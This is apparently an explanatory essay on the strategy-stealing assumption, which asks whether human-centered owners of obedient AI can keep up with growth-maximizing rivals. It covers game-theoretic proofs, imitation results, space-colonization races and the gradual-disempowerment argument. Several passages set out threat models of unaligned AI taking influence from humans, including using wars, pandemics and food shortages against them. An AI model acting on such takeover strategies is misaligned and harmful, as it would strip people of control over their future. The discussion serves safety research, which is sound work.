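# The strategy-stealing assumption: can human-centered owners of AI match owners who only maximize growth?

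## What the strategy-stealing assumption says

The strategy-stealing assumption is, roughly, that any strategy one party can use to gain influence over the long-run future is also available to another party of about the same size, even if the two want quite different things. AI safety researchers use it to think about whether people who care about human welfare could compete successfully against rivals, human or machine, who do not.

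The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) began *The strategy-stealing assumption* with an example in which unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans might then hope that, on average, at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up serving purposes they like. A symmetry argument, which Jessica Taylor had worked out as a theorem about coalitions, supports this hope. If humanity is divided into 99 groups with 1% of the resources each, and every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, each group should end up with as much as the AI, and all the groups together should have 99%.

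The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy it can use to capture a similar amount of flexible influence.

Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later what to use it for. The usual examples are money, computing power, territory and authority. Flexibility matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI whose only aim is to make paperclips can plan backward from that goal, but a human group has to gather things that would serve almost any purpose and choose the purpose later. The assumption is that the group loses little by working this way.

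Investing is the easiest strategy to copy, because an obedient AI can make the same investments as its rival and pay the proceeds into a different account. Alliances are harder to copy. Someone who prefers to work with like-minded people benefits in proportion to how many there are, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not vice versa. Christiano also imagined a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favor one set of values. The other side might have to set up a different parliament, and it is unclear whether even that would restore the balance.

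The obedient AI can search for good plans in the same way its rival does, so it doesn't need to spy on the rival or steal its plans. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment who commented on the 2019 post, suggested "strategy matching" as a better name. Dai also objected that an AI that defers to its owner's wishes may inherit the owner's mistakes, including a failure to see the point of a subtle long-term plan. Similarly, a person playing chess against a superhuman program may know that the program is taking the better squares but be unable to stop it without letting another program choose the moves. Christiano replied that he had in mind a broad instruction to acquire influence that the owner can use later and to keep the owner in control of it. Under that instruction the owner does let the AI choose the actions, and so depends on the AI to hand over the influence it gains.

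Dai also pointed out that people use the term in two senses. In the narrow sense, given above, a group can match its rival's influence. In the stronger sense, matching that influence also leads to an acceptable outcome. The stronger sense requires conversion, in which the owner turns accumulated resources into what the owner ultimately values. An owner could accumulate as many resources as a rival and still convert them badly.

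### Owner against owner

Christiano's example sets humans against AI that no human controls. Suppose instead that engineers solve the technical problem and every AI faithfully tries to do what its principal wants. The principal, or owner, is the person, firm or state whose instructions the AI follows. Owners would still compete, because they want different things. Some are human-centered, meaning that their final aims concern people's survival, welfare, freedom or considered wishes. Others may be growth maximizers, whose only aim is to have as many resources, or as much power, as possible. The question is then whether a human-centered owner with an obedient AI can gain about as much influence as a growth maximizer of the same size with an equally capable AI.

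Whether human-centered owners of AI can compete is a separate question from whether human workers can compete with machines. In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between labor, the values that direct the labor, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labor, the parents' care for their children directs it, and the children are what the parents value. This arrangement can work even if the guard doesn't love the children and the children can't fight.

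Carlsmith expects human labor to lose to machine labor almost everywhere once AI is advanced enough. Human values could still stay competitive if AI does the work, people direct it according to their values, and the proceeds go to whatever they care about. Carlsmith calls this a strange picture and doubts that values and competence separate so cleanly in practice, but it helps locate the problem that remains after alignment. Pointing an AI at good aims might be technically difficult, which would slow down anyone who tried. Solving alignment removes this handicap but leaves any handicap that comes from the aims themselves. If an owner refuses to lie or steal, a perfectly obedient AI also refuses, and a less scrupulous competitor may profit.

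The practical question is whether one's own values are at a disadvantage against rivals that might really arise. Carlsmith agreed that the assumption is false if it has to cover every value system. A member of his audience had raised the case of an agent whose only wish is to solve a nearly impossible computing puzzle, which would obviously call for unusual strategies. Carlsmith also admitted that critics have an unfairly easy task if they can choose any rival.

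### Where the idea came from

The name comes from the mathematics of games such as chess and Go. In a symmetric two-player game where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. The proof does not show how to play, and it needs both conditions. Chess fails the second condition because it has positions in which a player would rather not move, and Go fails the first when the second player gets bonus points. A contest among many owners over centuries is much further from these conditions than either game, so the argument gives an intuition for the assumption but does not prove it.

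The argument about values predates the name "strategy-stealing assumption". In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Carl Shulman (2012) imagined two civilizations that start to colonize space at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with happy lives, and the other wants only to spread. He argued that the first could spread almost as fast, because it could expand now and create the happy lives later.

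Five months later, in *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) argued more generally against the common fear that natural selection must eventually eliminate altruism. Anyone who cares about the future, whatever their motive, has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them. A person who wants a universe of happy people and a person who wants a universe of their own copies would therefore behave alike for a long time. On this view, selection favors patience, because patient investors earn more and end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about the distant future will put more effort into shaping it.

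History does not look much like this, and *Why might the future be good?* gives two explanations. Animals, including humans, seldom reason backward from distant goals, so evolution gave them direct drives to reproduce and acquire resources. Parents also cannot pass on their values intact. Charitable foundations have the same problem, because they must hire new staff, whose views slowly shift the foundation's values toward those of the population it hires from. Machines that plan over long periods and copy their aims exactly would remove both obstacles. A reader objected that people might fail to build such machines, with the right values, in time. Christiano agreed that the essay had not dealt with the transition, and put the chance of handling it successfully above 50% but below 90%.

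### Eleven ways it could fail

The 2019 post is mostly a list of exceptions. The table gives all eleven, with Christiano's own estimate of how much each one matters.

| Possible failure | Why copying might break down | Christiano's view in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI alignment | Humans can build capable AI but cannot make it pursue their aims | The most important failure |
| 2. Value drift over generations | Each generation gives way to one with different values | Not a great worry |
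| 3. Other alignment problems | Institutions with some agendas may be easier to build than others | Real, but less serious than AI alignment |
| 4. Human fragility | Humans must stay alive, so a rival can threaten them with plague | Storing people for later revival would work, but most would hate it |
| 5. Persuasion as fragility | A rival can change what the owner wants | Isolation is a defense, at a cost people may refuse |
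| 6. Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies may spread more easily than subtle values | More important than fragility |
| 7. Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority can threaten to destroy what the majority values | No strong view; could be a big deal |
| 8. Recklessness | Those who do not mind destroying the world can take useful risks | Probably not a big deal |
| 9. Short-term unity and coordination | Agents with simple, explicit values may combine more easily | Probably not a big problem |
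| 10. Simulations | Some influence may run through simulated civilizations | Very strange, but no obvious failure |
| 11. Other preferences | People also want things other than long-run influence | Probably small, though he was not confident |

Christiano concluded that the assumption is not really true, but is close enough that one can reason more or less as if it were and then examine the exceptions. Alignment researchers therefore need to show only that an AI's obedience does not stop its owner from keeping up with rivals, not that obedient AI will defeat all of them. Christiano added that besides copying a minority's strategy, a large human majority can prevent the minority from doing harm.

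Other readers accepted most of the list but drew the opposite conclusion. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, praised the post's details but would have concluded that the assumption is "more-or-less totally false". Byrnes argued that unaligned AIs could use wars, pandemics and food shortages against humans with little risk to themselves. Humans would be quarreling with one another, bound by laws and taboos, and working with AI that safety precautions had made less capable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also found the post persuasive evidence that the assumption is mostly false. Mowshowitz thought the unaligned side would have more than its share of advantages even under nearly ideal conditions, and after the events of 2020 doubted that conditions would be close to ideal.

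These disagreements are about a contest between humanity and rogue AI, and about how many exceptions a rule of thumb can have and still be useful. Part of Byrnes's case doesn't apply to two owners who both have obedient AI, because they have the same alignment technology, and a growth maximizer who is a living person also needs food and air. Part of Christiano's case doesn't apply either, because human-centered owners may not be a majority, and then they can't count on stopping strategies they cannot copy.

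### Wasteful races and values at a disadvantage

Competition can go badly for human-centered owners in two ways that call for different remedies. One is a race that leaves everyone worse off. For example, two states may each build a large arsenal because the other is doing so, although both would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. Both would gain from an agreement to stop, though they may fail to reach one or to trust it.

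The other problem is an inherent disadvantage, and only this one is a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption. An owner who refuses to steal from others may lose ground to one who does, and the one who steals has no reason to want this changed. Carlsmith's extreme case is an owner with "locust-like" values, who wants growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Such an owner gains nothing from an agreement to limit them, just as someone who enjoys having weapons gains nothing from a disarmament treaty. Carlsmith thinks that writers on destructive competition often confuse the two problems, and so expect too much from coordination. If the rival does not want what an agreement offers, the remaining remedy is to limit the competition itself, for example by preventing anyone from creating agents with such values. That requires a good deal of control over what others may do,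 which Carlsmith finds frightening in its own right, because whoever holds that control could use it to oppress people or let the world stagnate.

The distinction helps in reading *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humans could lose control of their future even if every AI system does what its designers intend. In its account, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work. In the United States, labor receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI replaces that labor, households lose their main source of income, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens.

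Some of the pressures Kulveit and colleagues describe are wasteful races. States compete to develop AI because they fear falling behind one another, so the researchers call for international coordination. Other pressures seem to put human-centered owners at an inherent disadvantage. A company that keeps humans in charge of important decisions because it thinks they should be may lose business to a company that doesn't, and the second company has no wish to change that.

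The strategy-stealing assumption does not address the loss of wages. It applies to parties with similar resources, and people whose only asset is their ability to work may have far fewer resources by the time the comparison begins. Even if the assumption held perfectly among owners of AI, it would not help people who own neither AI nor the capital to acquire it.

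## A 99 percent majority that copies a 1 percent rival

Copying a rival provably works in the simple game that Jessica Taylor used for the theorem behind Christiano's 99% example.

The game has n players. They all choose at the same time, each from the same list of actions, and then receive shares of a single unit, which can stand for all the influence there is over the future. The shares may also depend on a fact about the world, x, that the players don't know. Write S(i; x; a₁, …, aₙ) for the share that player i receives when the fact is x and the players choose actions a₁ to aₙ. The game has three rules:

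- No share is negative.
- The shares always add up to 1, which makes this a unit-sum game.
- Shares depend on what players do and not on who they are. If two players swap actions, they also swap shares, and everyone else's share stays the same.

The last rule is symmetry. For any reshuffling p of the players, S(p(i); x; a₁, …, aₙ) = S(i; x; aₚ₍₁₎, …, aₚ₍ₙ₎). Player i, after taking over the action of player p(i), gets what player p(i) got before. Taylor wrote this formula incorrectly, which is easy to do. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, found the same error in a 1986 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, and proved that with three or more players the incorrect version forces everyone's payoffs to be identical. Every player would then always get 1/n, leaving nothing to prove. Taylor's proof uses the correct idea, so the result stands.

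A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, and its policy is the rule they use. A policy can involve chance, for example taking one action with probability 60% and another with probability 40%.

### The proof with 100 players

Suppose player 100 is the rival and the other 99 form the majority. The majority knows the rival's policy, but nobody knows x.

1. The majority splits into 99 groups of one player each.
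2. Each of the 99 follows the rival's policy. If the policy is to roll a die, each player rolls a separate die.
3. Pick any one of the 99 and imagine that player trading places with the rival. Both follow the same policy, so the trade doesn't change the probability of anything the 100 players might do. By symmetry, the two have the same expected share.
4. The same is true of all 99, so all 100 expected shares are equal. They add up to 1, so each is 1/100.
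5. The rival therefore expects 1/100 and the majority expects 99/100.

These are averages, and the rival may get more on a lucky roll. But the result holds for every possible x, so the majority doesn't need to guess which x is true.

Taylor had illustrated this advantage in an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*. Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, people cannot agree which, and each solar panel absorbs only one of the colors. An AI whose owner has no view can copy what everyone else is buying. If 60% of all panels absorb green, the AI spends 60% of the owner's panel budget on green panels and 40% on blue ones. The owner will then produce the same fraction of the world's energy whichever color the sun turns, though an owner who guessed correctly would do better.

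Taylor applied the same method to disagreements about how much the distant future matters and which parts of the universe are best to settle. In each case the AI estimates what kinds of power the rival will try to acquire and acquires the same kinds for its owner. Copying the rival protects only the owner's relative position. If everyone has bought mostly green panels and the sun turns blue, an owner who copied will be as short of energy as everyone else.

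The proof also works when the rival is a coalition. The majority splits into groups as large as the rival coalition, and each group copies the coalition's whole policy. If the majority has at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, it can form at least k−1 such groups. Each group has the same expected share as the rival, so the rival gets at most 1/k and the majority gets at least (k−1)/k. Any players left over can't weaken these bounds, because their shares can't be negative.

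### Majorities that get less than their size

With 99 players out of 100, k is 100 and the guarantee equals the majority's size. A majority of 60% falls short of two thirds, so k can only be 2, and the theorem guarantees it only half of the total.

A five-player game shows that this gap is real. Each player chooses red or blue. Players who chose the more common color each pay one dollar, and the others split the money. If all five choose the same color, nobody pays. Two allies play against a coalition of the other three and always choose one red and one blue.

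If all three choose blue, there are four blues and one red, and the three lose a total of $3 to the two allies. If the three choose two blues and one red, there are three blues and two reds, and each red receives $1.50. The three pay $2 and receive $1.50, so they still lose 50 cents. The other combinations are mirror images of these, so the majority loses whatever it does, even if it sees its opponents' choices first.

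The payoffs in this game add up to zero. Adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 5 turns it into a unit-sum game, in which the coalition of three, 60% of the players, gets exactly half of the total payoff. Taylor's bound therefore cannot be improved for a majority of this size. Two of the three can copy the rival pair, but the third has no partner and loses. In a seven-player version, a coalition of four splits into two pairs and beats a coalition of three, so being the majority is not itself a disadvantage.

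The gap shrinks quickly as the majority grows. A 70% majority can guarantee itself about 67%, and an 85% majority about 83%.

Coalitions with less than half of the players have no such protection. Taylor's other theorem describes a game in which only the players who choose the most popular action get anything. With 100 actions, a coalition of 51 players out of 100 can secretly pick one at random and all choose it. An outsider has a 1% chance of guessing correctly, so the coalition expects at least 99% of the total. Human-centered owners with 49% of the world's resources could be left with almost nothing if everyone else united against them. They could still do as well as one rival of their own size, because the proof's step about trading places doesn't depend on what the remaining players do.

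### What the proof needs

The theorem depends on five conditions, each of which can fail in real contests between owners. The last column of the table lists cases, discussed later, that test each condition.

| Condition | What happens without it | Cases that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal positions: an action brings the same result whoever takes it | The copier makes the rival's moves from a worse position | Unequal access to models and chips; keeping humans alive; persuasion aimed at owners |
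| Constant total | The copier and the rival may get equal shares of much less | The race for distant galaxies; an AI developer that limits itself; ransom demands and threats |
| Knowledge of the rival's policy | The copier doesn't know what to copy | Unequal access to models and chips |
| Ability to carry out the policy | The copier knows the best move but can't or won't make it | AI agents told to maximize profit; Cortés in Mexico |
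| Payoff in resources alone | The copier keeps up but gives up other things of value | Norway's oil fund; keeping humans alive |

Symmetry alone makes the copier and the rival equal, but it does not determine how much either will have. If the rival's strategy destroys half of everything, copying it may destroy still more, and an owner who cares about the destruction may prefer to yield. Wei Dai's counterexample, a game with a risky button that can make both players lose, relies on this weakness.

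An owner can also fall behind when the total being divided is fixed. Suppose two owners of equal size would normally split a market evenly, but one who cheats an honest competitor gets 60% of it. If both cheat, they split it evenly again. If only one cheats, the other gets 40%, even if they know exactly what the cheater is doing.

The theorem also counts only shares, so it leaves out conversion.

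### Copying from a different position

Taylor had doubts about the condition of equal positions, because in the real world the best way to gather resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has. A company that copies a rival's decision to build a port will gain little if it owns no coast. Taylor therefore suggested treating each "action" in the game as a general method for turning an agent's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. But it isn't obvious how to infer such a method from another agent's behavior, and Taylor left the problem open.

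The physicist Masahiko Ueda studies a formal version of the difficulty in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025). Ueda imagines two firms that both sell apple juice and orange juice. At one firm, Alice decides how much apple juice to make and Bob decides how much orange juice. Alice knows little about the apple juice market, so she copies Bob. She wants to be sure that, over many rounds, her average result will be no worse than Bob's, whatever the other players do and whichever action she starts with.

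Ueda proved that she can be sure of this only if the payoff from each action is the same whatever the other players do. This holds whether she copies Bob every time or only after doing worse than him. Few competitive situations meet this condition, since the profit from making more juice usually depends on how much the other firm makes. In one of Ueda's examples, the copier and the friend take the same action forever, so copying can't help, but the copier gets −1 in every round and the friend gets 1 because their opponents behave differently. Ueda also showed that a copier who occasionally tries other actions can become unbeatable in some games where plain copying loses.

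Alice simply copies Bob's action, which is much cruder than what Taylor had in mind. An obedient AI that searches for its own plans would start from its owner's situation, so the owner would no longer build ports without a coast. That would answer part of the objection, but it wouldn't make the two owners' situations equally good.

Symmetry also rules out actions aimed at a particular player. Suppose each of five people names a partner, and anyone who isn't in a matching pair pays a dollar to each of the others. Two people who name each other can beat the other three. The game breaks Taylor's rule, even though it looks fair, because "name player 2" means something different when player 2 does it. Owners who can boycott or attack a chosen competitor are in a game more like this one.

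### Knowing what to copy

The theorem gives the majority full knowledge of the rival's policy, which few competitors have. A majority that understands the game well enough doesn't need that knowledge. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) examines symmetric games in which payoffs add up to zero and everyone else combines against player 1. Each of these games has a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which all players follow the same policy, none can gain by changing policy alone, and everyone's expected payoff is zero. If the majority follows that policy, player 1 can't expect more than zero, whatever policy player 1 chooses. In a unit-sum game, this means an expected share of at most 1/n.

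Copying is therefore most useful when nobody can work out the equilibrium, for example because people disagree about the color of the future sun.

A majority that acts together can sometimes do better than its size would suggest. In a game called odd man out, each of three players chooses "one" or "two", and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them one unit. Buck and colleagues showed that two allies who secretly make the same random choice can make the third player lose one unit per round on average. If the allies must choose independently, they can't push the third player's expected payoff below zero.

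Taylor was wary of strategies that need a secret of this kind, because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. In odd man out, a third player who learns the allies' number can match it, and then nobody pays. Copying needs less secrecy because each group shares its random choices among only as many players as the rival coalition does, and 99 groups of one player have nothing to share. The proof would still fail if the rival could see each copier's choice before making its own, since the copiers would not have the same information.

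Often a competitor can see only what its rival has already done. Peter Duersch, Jörg Oechssler and Burkhard Schipper became interested in this situation after an experiment in which people competed against computer programs in a two-seller market. On average, the people easily beat every program except one, which copied the action of whichever player had done better in the previous round.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, then analyzed this rule in symmetric two-player games that repeat forever. They matched the copier against the toughest opponent they could, one who never makes a mistake and always knows what the copier will do next. The opponent can build an unlimited lead only if the game contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, where a copier who starts with rock loses to paper, then switches to paper and loses to scissors, and so on. In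 many other games, including simple models of arms races and price competition, the opponent's total lead stays below a fixed limit. In some of them, it never exceeds the largest possible margin in a single round.

This is encouraging for owners who know little about their rivals' plans, but it depends on having another round. An owner who loses control of a critical resource in the first round may have no chance to copy the rival's move.

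### An AI that serves every goal equally well

One owner may also be able to do more than another because the same AI serves the first owner's goals better. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to measure this in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*.

Hubinger's measure ranks all the actions an AI could take by how well they serve a given goal. A quantilizer is an imaginary system that picks at random from the top fraction of this ranking, such as the top 10%, giving more weight to simple actions than to complicated ones. Hubinger looks for the fraction at which the quantilizer does as well as the AI. An AI that does as well as a random pick from the top 1/1,024 has 10 bits of optimization power for that goal, because halving the list 10 times leaves 1/1,024 of it.

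An AI, or a method of training AI, is compatible with strategy-stealing if its optimization power, measured in bits, has a small standard deviation across the goals people might want it to pursue. The measure uses rankings so that it can compare easy goals with hard ones. An AI can score highly on a very hard goal even if it achieves little in absolute terms, as long as few other plans would achieve more.

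Suppose an AI has 20 bits of optimization power for making profits and 10 bits for leaving the world in a good state. The plans it finds for profit are about the best in a million, but its plans for the world are only about the best in a thousand. The AI would then serve a growth maximizer much better than a human-centered owner, even though it obeys both.

Hubinger's own example has a single owner, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wants Google to make money but presumably also wants other people to be happy and the world to be in good shape. If an obedient AI is much better at making money, Pichai might give it a great deal of power to do so, either without seeing the danger or because competitors are doing the same. His other values would then lose out over time.

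Hubinger earlier called much the same property value-neutrality. It concerns the goals a single AI might serve, while Christiano's assumption compares different parties. Hubinger expects most early advanced AIs to be very similar, because copying an existing system is easier than designing a new one. If so, the two ideas largely coincide, and a weakness in the common design would handicap every owner whose aims are hard to measure.

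One critic asked why people couldn't tell the AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it has worked out the others. They could, but they might fall behind an owner who didn't. The critic also doubted that skill can be cleanly separated from the goals it serves. If it can't, a perfectly neutral AI would be hard even to define.

Another reader objected that the measure treats simple and complex goals differently. A design might work equally well for every goal but have the goal written into its program. A complex goal needs a longer program, and the measure gives longer programs less weight, so equally good programs for that goal count as rarer. The AI therefore scores higher for serving a complex goal even though it serves it no better. The reader proposed correcting for the length of the goal's description, and Hubinger agreed. Another commenter wondered whether the correction would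 hide a real difference, because an AI with a fixed goal doesn't yet serve other goals, even if changing it would be easy. The correction matters for comparing owners because "own as much as possible" takes far fewer words to describe than human welfare.

### Whether the theorem deserves its influence

*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a post written under Hubinger's guidance, makes the most direct criticism of the whole framework. It argues that the game theory behind the term "basically never applies in a direct sense" to the situations in which AI researchers use the term. In competition over the future, many parties act at once, and each can end up with part of the prize.

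Taylor's theorems fit that situation better, but according to the post they only weakly support Christiano's model. One concerns a very special game, and the other applies only to coalitions of a certain size that know their opponents' strategies. The post also expresses doubt that people could make the assumption true in practice, because they would first have to solve many other problems.

Even so, *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* keeps the framework as a way to organize intuitions about competition. Success often depends on controlling a single resource, and the way to get it may be so obvious that nobody needs to copy anyone. In a later discussion, other readers defended the term because, in their experience, people who mention strategy-stealing seldom assume it works. They usually want to know why it fails in a particular situation and how much the failure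 matters.

If all the theorem's conditions held, an owner who copied a rival of the same size could expect to do as well as the rival. When an owner can't expect this, at least one condition must fail, and the practical task is to find out which one and how much worse off the owner is as a result.

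## Two owners competing for distant galaxies

Writers on the strategy-stealing assumption often test it on an imagined race to settle other galaxies. Almost all the matter and energy that anyone from Earth could use is outside the solar system, so an owner who cares about the very long run has more at stake there than in any contest on Earth. The race also simplifies the comparison, because the two sides can have the same technology and differ only in what they want the galaxies for.

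### Expanding first and converting later

Carl Shulman's 2012 essay gives the main argument for copying a rival's strategy. In it, one civilization wants happy lives and the other only wants to spread. Shulman calls the first the Eudaimonians, after the Greek word for flourishing, and the second the Locusts. Both spread by sending out self-replicating probes, which are machines that land near a star, build copies of themselves and launch the copies toward other stars.

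Each probe has to carry an engine, fuel, manufacturing equipment and an AI with enormous amounts of astronomical and technical data. An instruction to create happy lives after the expansion might add a billionth to the data. The data is a small part of the probe's mass, so Shulman estimates that the instruction might slow the expansion by only a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days of travel.

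Shulman argues that chance would matter far more than a four-day difference between the two sides. Stars are unevenly spaced, meteorites would hit some probes, and radiation from exploding stars would damage others. Four days would decide who got a galaxy if both sides' probes flew there without such variation and the first to land kept it.

The universe's expansion carries distant galaxies away so quickly that probes can reach only those within a few billion light-years, which limits how much a tiny handicap can add up. In an endless race, the faster side would eventually surround the slower one. Shulman also doubts that the Eudaimonians would lose their purpose on the way. Living things mutate, but computers can correct errors by comparing several copies of the same data.

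The Locusts might also burn resources to travel faster, for example by taking apart solar systems for fuel. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to do the same as long as it increases the resources they can eventually turn into good lives. They would stop as the unclaimed galaxies ran out, because burning the last ones would gain them nothing.

Christiano has similarly argued that a delay of a few decades matters little when the resources will last for billions of years, since fifty years is one part in 200 million of ten billion years. This is clearly right for an owner who expands alone. But a rival who leaves fifty years earlier at the same speed will reach every galaxy fifty years earlier, and could take all of them unless chance differences in travel time are larger than the head start.

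### A rival who burns what it wins

Carlsmith's counterexample is a rival with locust-like values, who burns resources for the sake of burning them. Suppose that burning a galaxy would get the rival's probes to the next one 1% faster. The rival would burn it, but an owner who wanted to use galaxies would refuse, and so would an AI that wanted to turn them into paperclips.

Shulman's Eudaimonians copy their rivals' burning of resources only when it returns at least as much as it uses up. To match Carlsmith's locust, a human-centered owner would have to destroy the things it hoped to convert, so it could keep up and still end with nothing it wanted. The locust has no reason to agree to stop, and showing restraint first won't change its behavior. Carlsmith compares such restraint to cooperating with an agent that always defects.

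Only some growth maximizers are locusts in this sense. The dangerous rival values the expansion itself. An owner who wants to hold as many resources as possible loses a galaxy by burning it, so that owner would also object to the 1% bargain and could join an agreement against it.

No one today has such values in pure form. Carlsmith thinks competition could still push values in that direction, because anyone who begins to value power or growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage. Carlsmith later regretted the word "locust", which suggests a pest, and considered "power maximizer" instead.

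A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that a civilization that restrained such competition at home might later meet aliens who had not. Carlsmith accepted that the aliens would probably win, but guessed that life is too rare for any aliens to be within reach.

### Racing for one more galaxy

In an online exchange about the assumption, Wei Dai used a small model to show how much a race could burn. Two owners, A and B, each own half of galaxy 1 and compete for galaxy 2. Each burns part of its half, and its share of galaxy 2 equals its share of everything the two have burned. If A burns cA and B burns cB, A ends up with

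(0.5 − cA) + cA/(cA + cB).

The first part is what A keeps of galaxy 1, and the second is what A wins of galaxy 2. A gains by burning more until the amount it would win by burning a little more equals the amount burned, which happens when cB/(cA + cB)² = 1. B is in the same position, so both burn the same amount, c. Then c/(2c)² = 1, which gives c = 0.25. Each owner keeps 0.25 of galaxy 1 and wins half of galaxy 2, for a total of 0.75. If they had agreed to burn nothing and split galaxy 2, each would have 1.

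The two owners lose a quarter of everything but remain equal, so the race is wasteful but doesn't put either at an inherent disadvantage. That changes if B cares only about galaxy 2, a case Dai did not consider but the same formula covers. B then burns its whole 0.5, since galaxy 1 is worth nothing to it. A's best reply is to burn the amount cA for which 0.5/(cA + 0.5)² = 1, or about 0.21.

| What the owners do | A's share of galaxy 2 | A's total | B's total |
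|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree to burn nothing | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both burn 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B burns 0.5, A burns nothing | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B burns 0.5, A burns 0.21 | 29% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| B burns 0.5, A burns 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A can match B exactly by burning everything too, but it is then no better off than if it had burned nothing and let B take galaxy 2. A does best by accepting a smaller share.

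The damage grows if the race continues. Suppose the two compete in the same way for each further galaxy up to a tenth, and B burns everything it has each time. Even if A plans the whole race perfectly, it ends with about 0.67 of a galaxy and B with about 0.93. More than eight galaxies are lost. Two owners who wanted to use the galaxies could have agreed to keep five each. A still has about 42% of what is left, so its share looks tolerable even though it has lost most of what it could have had.

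### How much burning can buy

These results depend on the assumption that burning more always wins more. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher in the exchange with Dai, doubts it. His best guess, which he said he had not looked into seriously, is that an owner could send a huge number of probes at close to top speed using a tiny fraction of its resources. If burning 0.01 of a galaxy were enough to get the full benefit, each owner in Dai's model would keep 0.49 of galaxy 1, win half of galaxy 2 and end with 0.99. A locust that burned the rest of its half would win no more of galaxy 2.

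Dai replied that the energy a probe needs grows without limit as it approaches the speed of light. This is true, but the extra energy saves less and less time. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and saves around 9,000 years on a journey of a million light-years. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and saves only about 900 years. Those 900 years could still decide who lands first, but each further saving is smaller and more easily cancelled out by chance.

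Dai accepted that the argument from speed was inconclusive and argued instead from the number of ships. An owner could send more colony ships, and warships to escort them, even if none of them flew any faster. Colonies along the way might also have new targets worth using resources on, provided that probes can't cross the universe in one flight and that colonies can quickly turn matter into energy without waiting for stars to burn. But if one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, as some calculations suggest, then most of what an owner wins on the way comes too late to speed up the race.

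In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) examined the opposite case, in which colonists have to stop many times. They settle an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and then launch "seeds" toward other oases. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. Colonists have different aims and pass them on to their descendants, and Hanson asked who would be at the front of the expansion after many generations.

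The colonists at the front are those who move at the highest speed they can sustain. There, only one of all the seeds launched from an oasis survives, on average, to settle another. If more than one survived, some colonists could leave a little sooner or fly a little farther, still replace themselves, and pull ahead to become the new front. Over time, this process removes from the front anyone who spends resources on something other than speed. Hanson compared it to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

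Hanson's model leaves out agreements between colonies and does not cover in detail slower waves of colonists with other aims. Both omissions matter to a human-centered owner, who may not need to be at the front. Hanson (2008) pointed out in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that colonists could leave a few settlers at an oasis while the rest raced on. Leaving them there uses so few resources that competition selects against it only weakly. Invading even a moderately developed oasis would take more resources than it gained, so the settlers could keep their home. Their choices would determine what the region was like long after the front had passed.

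In a comment on Shulman's essay, Hanson directed him to this passage and agreed that patient colonists could end up with a large share of whatever had not burned. But they would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, which Hanson thought would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

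The 2008 chapter also assumes that no probe can reliably and quickly travel a million light-years in one voyage. If probes can instead fly straight to distant galaxies, there may be too few generations for selection to change anyone's values much. Hanson gave the chapter's full set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants.

Dai had another objection, which applies even if nobody burns anything. An advanced civilization could use a black hole to absorb its waste heat, and the amount a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass. If the value of resources grows in the same way, an owner with half of the mass can do only a quarter as much as an owner with all of it. Two owners with half each could then do only half as much together as a single owner could, so the total value depends on how they divide the mass. This would give them an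 extra reason to merge or fight.

### Attack and defense

An owner who has settled a galaxy still has to defend it. Greenblatt thinks there is a roughly 80% chance that whoever reaches resources first could defend them with little effort. On that view, leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Greenblatt was replying to Carlsmith, who often meets people who are sure that defense will win and finds their confidence surprising. If they are wrong, locusts could force everyone else into an arms race that no treaty would end.

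The argument for defense is mainly about distance. *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, an interview with a researcher who studies the far future, gives the example of a missile fired at someone on Mars. The missile takes months to arrive, and by then the target may have moved.

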